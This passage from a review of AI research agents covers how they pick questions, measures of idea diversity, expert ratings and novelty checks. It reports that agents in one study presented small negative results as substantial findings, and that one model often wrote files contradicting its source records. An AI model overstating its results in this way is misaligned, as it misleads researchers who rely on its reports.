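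Anthropic also found that its agents made much less progress when the team prescribed a sequence of steps, from proposing ideas to planning to writing code. Fujimura's long selection procedure also imposes structure, but Fujimura did not run the system without it. The procedure may have improved the questions, or it may only have led the agent to the same few datasets.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) varies both the model and the prompt, covering ten models and 2,400 runs. The agents worked in folders of records from imaginary public services, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing plans. Three of the prompts were open, for example "Do what you want." Results differed more between models than between prompts. Under the open prompts, the share of runs in which an agent produced a file or set itself a task ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus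 8B, though most of what Apertus wrote was boilerplate. Across all ten models, the share was 18.7% under the open prompts and 86% when the prompt named a task.

Pointing the models to the material without naming a task ("Have a look at the files and see what needs doing") hardly changed this. Nine of the models worked on a problem hidden in the records in about 3% of runs, compared with 4% under the open prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced an older Claude model for this prompt, did so in 87% of its runs, but 35% of its runs produced a file that contradicted the records. Many of the other models were small or came out before 2026, so their low figures are weak evidence of what current models do with an open instruction.

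A model's own tendencies are easier to see when nobody sets an area. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gave 20 models the same invitation to write about anything they wanted, in an empty workspace with web search and a command line. Most sessions consisted of web browsing, research summaries, creative writing or pictures of mathematics, and the more capable models especially favored the mathematics. Sessions were limited to ten turns, which is too short for a research project.

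Fujimura's first development run came closest to a research version of this test. Given no field and no selection procedure, the agent considered two questions, chose the birthday problem and finished in about 12 minutes, though it had three hours. Fujimura proposes running the current system without the hint about societal problems, which would show whether its selection procedure still leads to a better question.

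## How varied are the questions that these systems propose?

Fujimura's five runs kept using the same few datasets, which is easy to notice when reading five papers. Repetition among thousands of ideas has to be measured, and the scores that systems give to single ideas don't help. Every proposal can pass its novelty check even if the collection consists of variations on a few themes.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, print an example. They gave five research agents, all running on Google's Gemma-4-31B, the same five papers about neural networks that learn from graphs (sets of points joined by links). Such networks struggle to relate points that lie far apart, and the agents proposed these solutions:

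- **Single prompt:** process random walks through the graph with a polynomial form of attention.
- **AI Scientist:** process random walks with a state-space model, a type of network that handles long sequences cheaply.
- **ResearchAgent:** combine random walks, polynomial attention and messages between neighbouring points.
- **Agent Laboratory:** add a polynomial layer to a classic graph network.
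- **Co-Scientist:** learn how much weight each point should give to random walks, polynomial layers and messages from neighbours.

Random walks and polynomial layers both appear in the five papers. All five ideas might well pass a literature search as new, but they are five versions of one research direction.

The overlap is harder to see when the ideas go to different people, because nobody can spot it from a single suggestion. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, had Claude Haiku suggest one research direction to each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and paper titles. Twenty received distinct directions. The other four formed two pairs with near-duplicate suggestions, all about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. Each suggestion was plausible for the person who received it.

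### Comparing 219,655 ideas with human papers

Tang and Yang's study is the largest attempt to measure the variety of ideas that these systems propose. They grouped papers from 2020 to 2025 into 155 research areas across 12 fields, treating papers that cite the same work as related. They then drew 11,520 sets of five related "seed" papers from these areas and gave each set to four open models under five agent frameworks: a single prompt, the idea-writing stage of The AI Scientist, ResearchAgent, Agent Laboratory, and a version of Co-Scientist rebuilt from its published description. They also ran GPT-5.4 on some of the 2022 sets. Of 232,800 runs, 219,655 produced a usable idea.

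A language model then extracted the research question, method and keywords from every idea and human paper. Tang and Yang compared these extracts in several ways, mostly by embedding distance.

**Breadth** is the average embedding distance between all pairs of ideas in a research area. For *n* ideas,

breadth = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) · Σ d(*i*, *j*)

where the sum covers every pair once. Suppose three ideas A, B and C lie 0.2 (A and B), 0.6 (A and C) and 0.7 (B and C) apart. The breadth is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.5. Three ideas that all lie 0.5 apart get the same score, although the first set contains two near copies, so breadth can miss duplicates in a collection that is otherwise well spread. AI ideas had a breadth of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers from the same areas, a gap of 7.5%.

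The average embedding distance between an idea and the centre of its five starting papers was 0.322 for AI ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers.

Tang and Yang took the 10% of keywords that human papers in the field used most often in the following year and measured **coverage**, the share of those keywords that appears anywhere in a pool of ideas. AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords, and the later human papers covered 36.5%.

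| Source of ideas | Breadth | Distance from starting papers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 | 32.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 | 28.2% |
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 | 36.5% |

No framework did best on every measure. The single prompt, which had no literature search, stayed closest to the seed papers but covered the most keywords. Agent Laboratory moved furthest from the seed papers, but its ideas were the most alike. This may be because its prompt requires a plan that names the machine-learning models to use, whatever the field. That would move a proposal in sociology or medicine away from its seed papers and towards the other Agent Laboratory proposals. Ideas from different frameworks were 0.572 apart on average, so mixing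 frameworks closed about two-fifths of the gap in breadth.

AI ideas were spread less widely than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields. In mathematics, they were spread about as widely (0.008 wider, not a significant difference), but they still stayed closer to the seed papers and covered fewer of the next year's keywords.

Tang and Yang also used a language model to label what was new in each idea. Only 10.5% contained a research question absent from the five seed papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences. The 10.5% is a rough figure, since three models that repeated the labelling assigned the same label for the question in only 74% of cases. Still, the result is consistent with the graph example, in which every agent kept the problem and changed the technique.

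### Is the comparison fair?

The agents had to base an idea on five related papers, while a human paper counted as follow-on work if it cited just one of them. A paper can cite another for a dataset or a statistical test and be about something else. This link seems loose in Tang and Yang's data. If papers in an area are 0.599 apart on average, a paper picked at random from the area should lie about 0.44 from the centre of five others. The follow-on papers were only slightly closer, at 0.410. The gap in distance between the agents' ideas and the human papers therefore partly reflects the difference between the two tasks. A fairer test would give human researchers the same five papers and ask them for an idea.

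The same objection applies less strongly to breadth. An idea built from five papers tends to fall somewhere between them, which would narrow the collection a little even if the agent had no preference for familiar topics.

Coverage measures popularity more than variety. A question that nobody else takes up the next year adds nothing to the score, however original it is. Coverage also rises with the number of ideas in the pool. With only 2,400 runs, GPT-5.4 covered 7.3% of the keywords, but the human papers in that comparison covered just 14.2%. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the four open models, had the highest coverage among them.

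The weakest measure concerns citations. New ideas have none, so Tang and Yang gave each idea the average citation score of the 20 most similar human papers, adjusted for area and year. AI ideas scored 0.387 and human follow-on papers 0.492. When Tang and Yang tried this method on 16,500 human papers, the neighbours' score had a rank correlation of only 0.155 with a paper's own citations. The overall AI score is also lower than the score of every framework, which range from 0.411 to 0.427. An ordinary average can't be lower than all of its parts, so the overall and framework scores must have been calculated differently. Based on the framework scores, the gap between AI ideas and human papers is 0.065 to 0.081 rather than 0.105.

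Stronger models may not propose more varied questions. Four of the five models were small open ones. GPT-5.4 matched the human papers on the citation measure but had the lowest breadth of any model, at 0.518 against 0.585 for the human papers. Its runs made up only 1% of the total and used seed papers from a single year. However, Xu and colleagues found the same pattern: when they replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate research directions, the directions became more alike.

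A last problem is that embedding distance may not measure how different two ideas are. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give examples from a study of fitness products. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because the wording differed. Two GPT-4o ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope, had a similarity of 0.71 because both came with sensors, tracking and an app.

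Deng and colleagues sorted ideas by industry context, psychological need and type of product, and counted the combinations. With ten ideas each, 99 people covered 208 combinations and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions covered 89. The standardised gap between people and the model was two to three times as large on embedding measures as on category measures. So embeddings probably exaggerate the difference, but it also appears in the category counts.

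Tang and Yang reduced the problem by rewriting papers and ideas into the same form before comparing them. There is also some evidence that embedding measures match expert opinion. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked five experts which of two sets of research proposals was more diverse, and the measures agreed with them in 81% to 87% of cases. But AI agents wrote all of those proposals, so the check can't show whether embeddings treat human and AI writing alike.

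Tang and Yang's finding on breadth is, on balance, their most convincing. The gap is modest, but it appears in nearly every field and with every framework and model.

### Asking several models

If different models tended to propose different questions, a researcher could get variety by consulting several. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, tested whether they do, using 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Each model read 102 papers on materials science and biology and proposed a new hypothesis for each paper, ten times over.

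They counted distinct hypotheses with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different items a set really contains. It starts from a table of the similarities between every pair, divides it by the number of items, and takes the table's eigenvalues λ, which show how the variety is shared out among independent directions:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

A set of three ideas scores 3 if they are all unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If two are identical and the third is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, and the score is about 1.9.

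| Ten hypotheses from | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, same paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models instead of one added less than one distinct hypothesis. The comparison had no human baseline, and ten scientists who read the same paper might also propose many similar hypotheses. The prompt also required a hypothesis based on a gap or open question in the paper, which probably directed every model to the same few paragraphs.

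### Why the ideas cluster

One proposed cause of the low diversity is the training data. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) traces the problem first to gaps and biases in the data developers collect, which models then amplify by over-producing whatever is common. Bisht and colleagues add that scientific publishing favours positive results and accepted theories, so a model trained on the literature learns a field's consensus but little about what failed.

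Deng and colleagues suggest that each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, while every session with a model draws on the same pooled knowledge. Their results fit this account. People and GPT-4o added new categories at almost the same rate as they worked through their ten ideas, but people's first ideas were more varied. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered about 14 of the 28 categories, GPT-4o's covered about 9, and those of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, covered only about 4.

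This matters for the archive loop, which stops a system from repeating itself but doesn't vary its first idea. Two laboratories that run the same system with separate archives may begin with the same idea, much as each of Fujimura's runs began with a question about heat.

Post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant, may also narrow the questions. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews the research on narrowed output and finds that post-training is the cause studies identify most consistently.

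In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of output diversity at each step of post-training in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The figures below are changes in the average embedding distance between answers across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the original model's distance.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
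|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Preference training therefore explains only part of the lost variety, and it hardly mattered in the Think version. That version learned from the answers of just two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss to this narrow data. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement. In story writing, the finished models' stories beat the original model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but they resembled each other much more.

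None of the 15 tasks involved proposing research. Not every model narrows in this way, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied answers than the target data on some datasets. Bisht and colleagues say their results are consistent with preference training causing the narrowing, but they tested no models from before post-training, so their experiment can't separate the effect of preference training from that of shared data.

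The prompts may also narrow the ideas. Tang and Yang stress that every framework's prompt requires novelty, but the same prompts also require caution. The single prompt requires a "feasible" idea, The AI Scientist's rules out anything an academic laboratory couldn't afford, and Agent Laboratory's specifies "a very simple experiment". Keeping a known question and changing the method is a safe way to meet both requirements, and most of the ideas follow that pattern. This explanation is untested, but it would be easy to remove the cautious instructions and repeat some of the runs.

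Agents that talk to each other can also converge on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues had groups of agents discuss 20 topics in AI research and write over 10,000 proposals. When the groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score, which measures diversity, barely rose, from about 3.1 to 3.3. In another comparison, groups of agents playing junior researchers had a Vendi score of 8.08, and groups playing experts from different fields had a score of 4.65. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher, at 8.50 out of 10 versus 7.88.

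### What widens the range

The easiest way to get more varied ideas is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) told models to make each answer stand out from others that might be generated for the same task. This raised the average distance between answers by 0.04 for GPT-5.4, 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used about 10% more tokens. Automatic quality scores also rose. Having the model first name five broad directions and then spread its answers evenly over them worked even better. The tasks were short stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, so the gains may not carry over to research. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas of different models stayed close together, mostly around digital technology.

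Deng and colleagues got the largest improvement by giving each session a different persona, drawn at random from a large collection of invented people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They also had the model list short titles and make them more distinct before writing out the ideas. The table shows how many combinations 83 sessions or 83 people covered.

| Source of ideas | Combinations covered |
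|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 85 |
| GPT-4o, revising its titles | 152 |
| People | 196 |
| GPT-4o, personas and revised titles | 240 |

Random personas produced more varied ideas than a hand-picked set of famous fitness entrepreneurs. It is doubtful that the method suits research, because a retired politician may well have a useful idea about exercise equipment but probably not about graph networks. Deng and colleagues also did not measure the quality of the ideas.

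Their result counts against one of Karouzos and colleagues' conclusions, that changes at the time of use can't fix the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues based this mainly on switching off the models' written reasoning, which didn't bring the variety back. Personas, a different kind of change, did help.

Chen and colleagues found that groups of agents began with more varied proposals when each agent wrote down its ideas before seeing anyone else's, and that splitting a group into subgroups kept disagreement going for longer. In Station, Du and Chung instead have the agents list the assumptions that everyone shares and test at least one of them.

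Xu and colleagues change how a system chooses ideas instead of how it writes them. Their method, DivAlign, writes five candidate directions for each researcher and scores how well each one fits that person. It then picks one direction per researcher, preferring those with the highest value of

fit − 0.2 × (similarity to the closest direction already chosen)

DivAlign scores a research direction by how well it fits the researcher, and lowers the score if the direction is similar to one already chosen. A direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.7 to an earlier choice scores 0.66, while one with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.70, so DivAlign picks the second. For 95 AI researchers, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.704 with the pilot study's simple method to 0.608. Average similarity across all pairs fell from 0.331 to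 0.294. DivAlign kept 99.9% of the fit achieved by picking each person's best-fitting direction.

Those figures slightly overstate the method's benefit, because DivAlign minimises the same kind of similarity that Xu and colleagues use to evaluate it, and an AI judge scored the fit. But 16 researchers who compared sets of directions without knowing their source also preferred DivAlign's more often, for both variety and quality. The method is hard to apply in practice because a single system has to choose for everyone, whereas each researcher normally consults a model separately.

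To make ideas more varied across separate users, Bisht and colleagues propose that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a public database before testing it. Developers could then train models to propose ideas that the database doesn't already contain. They also suggest training models on the full range of experts' preferences instead of their average. They have tested neither proposal, and a database would help only if laboratories were willing to publish their hypotheses before they had results.

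## Do experts find the questions worth asking?

An AI system can propose hundreds of varied questions, none of which a specialist would spend a year on. To find out whether experts value the proposals, researchers have asked specialists to score ideas blind, carry them out, and grade agents' work on questions from the specialists' own papers.

### Rating ideas on paper

The best-known comparison is dated because it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared it with 49 researchers in natural-language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Each researcher picked one of seven topics, such as making models more factual, and had ten days to write up one idea for a new way of prompting a language model. An agent running on Claude wrote ideas on the same topics from the same instructions.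 A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style, and in a small test experts could not tell which ones came from the agent.

Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews, scoring 49 ideas by researchers, 49 that the agent had ranked highest, and 49 that one of the study's authors had picked by hand from the agent's output. The experts did not know where any idea came from.

| Average score, out of 10 | Researchers' ideas | Agent's ideas, ranked by the agent | Agent's ideas, picked by a person |
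|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The agent's ideas scored 0.8 points higher on novelty, a little under half a standard deviation, and the difference held up in three statistical tests. They scored 0.27 points lower on feasibility, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

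The agent and the researchers chose their ideas differently. The agent drafted 4,000 ideas per topic, about 200 of which were not near-duplicates, and submitted its top-ranked ones. Each researcher submitted a single idea after about five and a half hours of work. Most of the researchers (37 of 49) thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the researchers placed their submissions in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on in the past. Si and colleagues therefore compared top-ranked ideas from thousands of drafts with a fairly ordinary idea from each expert. That is a reasonable comparison for someone deciding whether to use such an agent, but it doesn't show that the model's typical idea is more novel than a researcher's. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends that expert comparisons report how many ideas a system generated and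 how it selected among them.

The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the ideas one half rated best and worst were also rated good and bad by the other half. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement on the same measure was 66% in a reviewing experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where reviewers read finished papers.

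The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10). An idea could therefore score well even if the reviewers doubted that it was feasible.

### Carrying the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out ideas from the first study. They assigned the ideas at random within each participant's preferred topics. Of the 43 researchers who finished, 19 had worked on another researcher's idea and 24 on one of the agent's, without knowing the source. Participants could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a paper of at least four pages. A new group of 58 reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

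| Average score, out of 10 | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The agent's ideas lost significantly more points than the researchers' ideas on all four scores, which erased the agent's lead and left its ideas slightly behind. With only 43 projects, this final difference was not statistically significant. When Si and colleagues counted every review separately, the difference was significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but that test overstates the evidence because four or five reviews of the same project are not independent.

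Part of the fall is probably due to chance in which ideas were selected. The 24 agent ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the average for all the agent's ideas in the first study was about 5.5. The 19 ideas from researchers had scored slightly below their group's average. When ratings are this noisy, a batch that scores unusually high the first time tends to score lower the second time by chance alone. If the fall is measured from each group's average in the first study, the agent's ideas lost about 1.0 point more on effectiveness than the researchers' ideas, instead of 1.8 points more. That is still a large difference on a scale where most ideas score between 3 and 7.

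Reviewers' scores for the proposals were also a poor guide to how the projects would turn out. On most measures, scores before and after were only weakly correlated, and the agent's ideas that excited reviewers most as proposals tended to excite them less afterwards. Novelty scores fell, probably because reviewers who read a full paper noticed overlaps with earlier work that they had missed in a short proposal.

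### Which sub-questions do agents choose?

Each idea in these two studies was a single proposal for a method. Larger research questions lead to chains of smaller ones, and Du and Chung (October 2026) tested whether agents follow the same chains as experts. People set the main question, and the agents in Station chose the sub-questions.

Du and Chung took the main questions from three papers that ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, had selected for oral presentation. They gave Station the questions and the necessary models or software, withheld the findings and switched off internet access. Before any run began, they divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items. An item counted as recovered only if Station's final report stated the finding and gave evidence for it. GPT-5.5 scored the reports. As a check, an author of one of the three papers scored six reports without knowing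 which system had written them, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 items.

The other systems received the same questions and at least as much experiment time. The range for AI Scientist-v2, the template-free version of The AI Scientist, covers runs with three different models.

| Main question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a program trained on a box-pushing puzzle plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
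| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The conference chose these papers, which implies that experts found their questions worth asking, so a recovered finding suggests that an agent arrived at a sub-question experts value. Station was much better at the opening steps than at the later ones. In the puzzle task, it recovered 99% of the findings about whether the program's internal activity represents future moves, but only 61% of those about altering the plan by changing that activity. It also missed the finding that the program plans from both ends, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In the language-model task, it recovered every finding that established the structure, but only 18.5% of those about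 what the structure is useful for.

The gap between Station and the other systems probably overstates how much better Station's judgement is. A list of a dozen findings favours breadth, and Station has six agents working in different directions, while The AI Scientist keeps one branch of its search at the end of each stage. Du and Chung don't attribute the gap to Station's lack of a central controller, because the systems also differ in their models and workflows.

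The models may have seen some of the answers in training, since the puzzle paper came out in April 2025 and their training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026. But the other systems ran on the same models and recovered at most 19% of that paper's findings, so memory alone doesn't explain Station's result.

### Keeping agents on a question

Du and Chung attribute Station's success to persistence, which the Supervisor and Meta Reflection are meant to encourage. The Supervisor is the run's GPT agent, which takes on the role after publishing a paper inside Station. It holds the other agents to their chosen directions for at least 60 ticks at a time, but it is instructed to approve nearly all first proposals and never to suggest a topic. It therefore does much more to keep agents working on their questions than to judge whether those questions are good.

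Meta Reflection addresses whether a question is worth asking. One of its prompts warns against "attractor tasks", such as proving at length that a method doesn't work when everyone already doubts it. In the puzzle task, one agent had been studying how the program updates its information about walls and corridors, which never move. After a reflection pointed out that this had little to do with planning, the agent applied the same analysis to the boxes, which do move.

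When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms, recovery in the puzzle task fell from 75.8% to 57.9% of the 11 findings. Recovery fell most for findings that required an agent to build on its earlier results. The average project also shortened from 67 ticks to 55.5. The test covered one task with three runs in each condition, and it can't separate the effects of the two mechanisms because both were removed together.

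Du and Chung also report that agents deepened or checked their existing work after 71.7% of reflections. That figure would be more informative if compared with how often agents did so during ordinary stretches of the run, since agents under a 60-tick commitment would often do so anyway.

### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect, the habit of studying what is easy to study, is named after a joke about a man who searches for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. Du and Chung cite articles that describe the effect in human research on diabetes and family relationships. They argue that AI agents are especially prone to it in open-ended work, where no score shows whether a question was worth the effort.

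The task on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and have to remember earlier inputs, shows how this happens. The original paper explains how the networks represent those inputs over time and how they forget them. Station's agents often worked on improving the networks' memory when capacity was limited, which gave them a score to raise. They recovered 54% of the findings about limited capacity but only 7% of those about how nonlinear networks, the more realistic kind, suddenly drop outdated information. Du and Chung point out that improving memory is also a worthwhile subject, so neither mechanism would necessarily discourage it. A commitment rule can make matters worse, because it also holds an agent to a question that was a poor choice from the start.

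The most direct evidence on the agents' taste in questions is less favorable than the recovery rates. In the puzzle task, the agents wrote 24 proposals that did not overlap with the original paper's findings. Du and Chung had one of that paper's authors rate them from 1 to 5, and 75% scored 1 or 2. The author said the proposals dwelt on minor details whose answers would help little with the main question. The rating excluded the proposals that did overlap, which would presumably have scored higher.

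One person's ratings are weak evidence, especially given how little Si and colleagues' reviewers agreed with each other. The rater had also taken a particular approach to the same problem and may have undervalued others. Du and Chung report no ratings of human proposals for comparison, and plenty of researchers' own unused ideas might also score 1 or 2. On the other hand, Stephen Chung co-wrote both the Station study and the original puzzle paper, so the rater was either Chung or one of Chung's co-authors and had little reason to be harsh.

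### Agents on experts' unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could produce a study that experts would accept, which is harder than recovering items from a list. The study took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models in Station. One question was how a language model's personas are organised and how far people can control them, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and web access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

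| Score | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

Both graders noted that the agents' starting hypotheses were similar to the graders' own initial approaches, so the agents did not fail for lack of sensible ideas. The agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets, and gave it up when the test failed. The personas agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but it settled on one method after five hours. Both agents dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and did not fundamentally change their approach after that, although they finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

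Similarly, when reviews by other AI systems found basic faults in the design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of choosing a different experiment. They also presented small negative results as substantial findings. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, objected that it concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal exists.

A few minor findings did interest the graders. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The personas agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. Before the runs, the median forecast from twelve of the study's collaborators was a 60% chance that the agents would produce something of interest to the original authors, and a 30% chance that they would produce a paper worth at least a weak acceptance.

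The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been hard on a different approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Bias alone is unlikely to explain the low scores, since both papers broke the conference's page limit and the reviews describe specific reasoning errors. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex tool, and nearly all the same failures appeared. They plan further runs with newer models and better supporting software.

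These results are closer to the Station study's than they appear from the headline figures. In both studies, the agents started with questions that resembled the experts' but struggled to decide what to do next when an early test was unclear. Station's Supervisor rejects almost any change of direction that follows an early failure. It might have kept the personas agent on its best hypothesis for longer, but nobody has tested the Supervisor on Kirgis and colleagues' questions.

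### When agents and people ask the same thing

However, some evidence suggests that experts do value the questions agents pursue. Du and Chung also gave Station two questions that had no original paper to recover, and some of the agents' results matched papers that human researchers published after the models' training data ended. In some ways this is better evidence than a rating, because the researchers valued the question enough to work on it.

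One of the tasks concerned subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes on a trait, such as a liking for cats, to a "student" model that trains only on number sequences the teacher wrote. The students learn through LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute and adds small adjustable parts to a model. The "rank" is the size of those parts. Station's agents found that the trait passes on best at an intermediate rank. They then investigated why, and traced most of the effect to a few directions in the model's early layers. Nief and colleagues independently reported both findings in 2026. The agents then asked whether training only the early layers could rescue a failed transfer, and found that it could, which Du and Chung believe is new.

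The other task was about models that describe images and sometimes mention things the images don't show. The agents reduced these errors by halving the output of one component in each of the model's last two layers. Guo and colleagues published a similar method and explanation.

These matches show that agents can come up with questions that specialists are pursuing at the same time. How much credit the agents deserve depends on their instructions. For subliminal learning, Du and Chung had suggested testing how sensitive the effect is to the training settings, and the rank is one of the first settings a researcher would vary. For the image task, they had told the agents to find the parts of the model responsible for each kind of error and modify them. Du and Chung also searched the agents' output by hand for interesting findings, so the matches don't show what share of the agents' questions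 were good.

Asking the same question as human researchers doesn't guarantee a sound answer either. Du and Chung cite later work by Lawrence Feng, who found that the advantage of an intermediate rank disappears when researchers adjust the learning rate for each rank and use enough data. The human team and the agents may therefore both have been studying a side effect of their settings.

### Experts outside AI research

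Nearly all of these ratings come from AI researchers judging ideas about AI, but research in other fields has begun. Fujimura cites an online report by Fan Nie, Zihao Wang and colleagues (2026) that examines whether a system of agents can propose questions that experts in mathematics, statistics, theoretical computer science and physics find interesting.

Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn ran a much larger survey with SciMuse, their system that combines a language model with a map of concepts drawn from 58 million papers to write ideas tailored to each researcher. Frontier's *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026), a summary of their paper, reports that more than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,400 ideas and found about a quarter interesting. The figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of a colleague's suggestions they would find interesting.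 How useful the ideas are also depends on who sorts them. A scientist can skim forty suggestions in an hour and keep ten, but an automated scientist that ran experiments on all forty would spend most of its budget on questions the expert would have dropped.

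## Can these systems tell whether an idea is new?

An automated scientist can also waste its budget on a question that someone has already answered, so most of these systems compare each idea with earlier work before they run experiments. This check can let an old idea through or wrongly reject a new one. Wrong rejections are harder to notice because nobody reads the rejected ideas, whereas a knowledgeable reader may recognise an old idea in a finished paper.

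### What the checks do

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the novelty checks in existing systems. The table shows the main kinds.

| Kind of check | System | How it decides | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search with an AI judge | The AI Scientist (2024 version) | The model searches for up to ten rounds; if it reaches no decision, the idea fails | Ideas that pass go to experiments |
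| Literature search with an AI judge | CoI-Agent ("Chain of Ideas") | The model makes up to three searches and rejects only near copies | A rejected idea goes back for rewriting, along with the paper it resembles |
| Literature search with an AI judge | Si and colleagues' agent | The model compares the proposal with the most similar papers one by one; a single match is enough to reject it | A ranked list of proposals |
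| Rating out of five | ResearchAgent | The model rates originality without searching | The best-rated version; it never rejects an idea |
| Word overlap | AutoResearchClaw | A program counts keywords shared with papers it finds | A recommendation to a person: proceed, differentiate or abort |
| Ranking against other ideas | Robin | An AI judge compares candidates in pairs, with novelty as one of five criteria | A ranked list for laboratory scientists |
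| Ranking against other ideas | AI-Researcher | The model picks the most novel of five ideas | One idea; the system drops the other four |

Mistakes do more harm in some of these systems than in others. The 2024 AI Scientist discards an idea it wrongly rejects, while ResearchAgent only revises an idea it rates low. Ranking has a different weakness, because one of five ideas always ranks first even if all five are old.

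The template-free AI Scientist has no separate novelty check because it searches the literature while writing the idea. Google's Co-Scientist first does a quick review without a search and discards hypotheses that seem unoriginal, then compares the rest with the literature.

### An audit of seven checks

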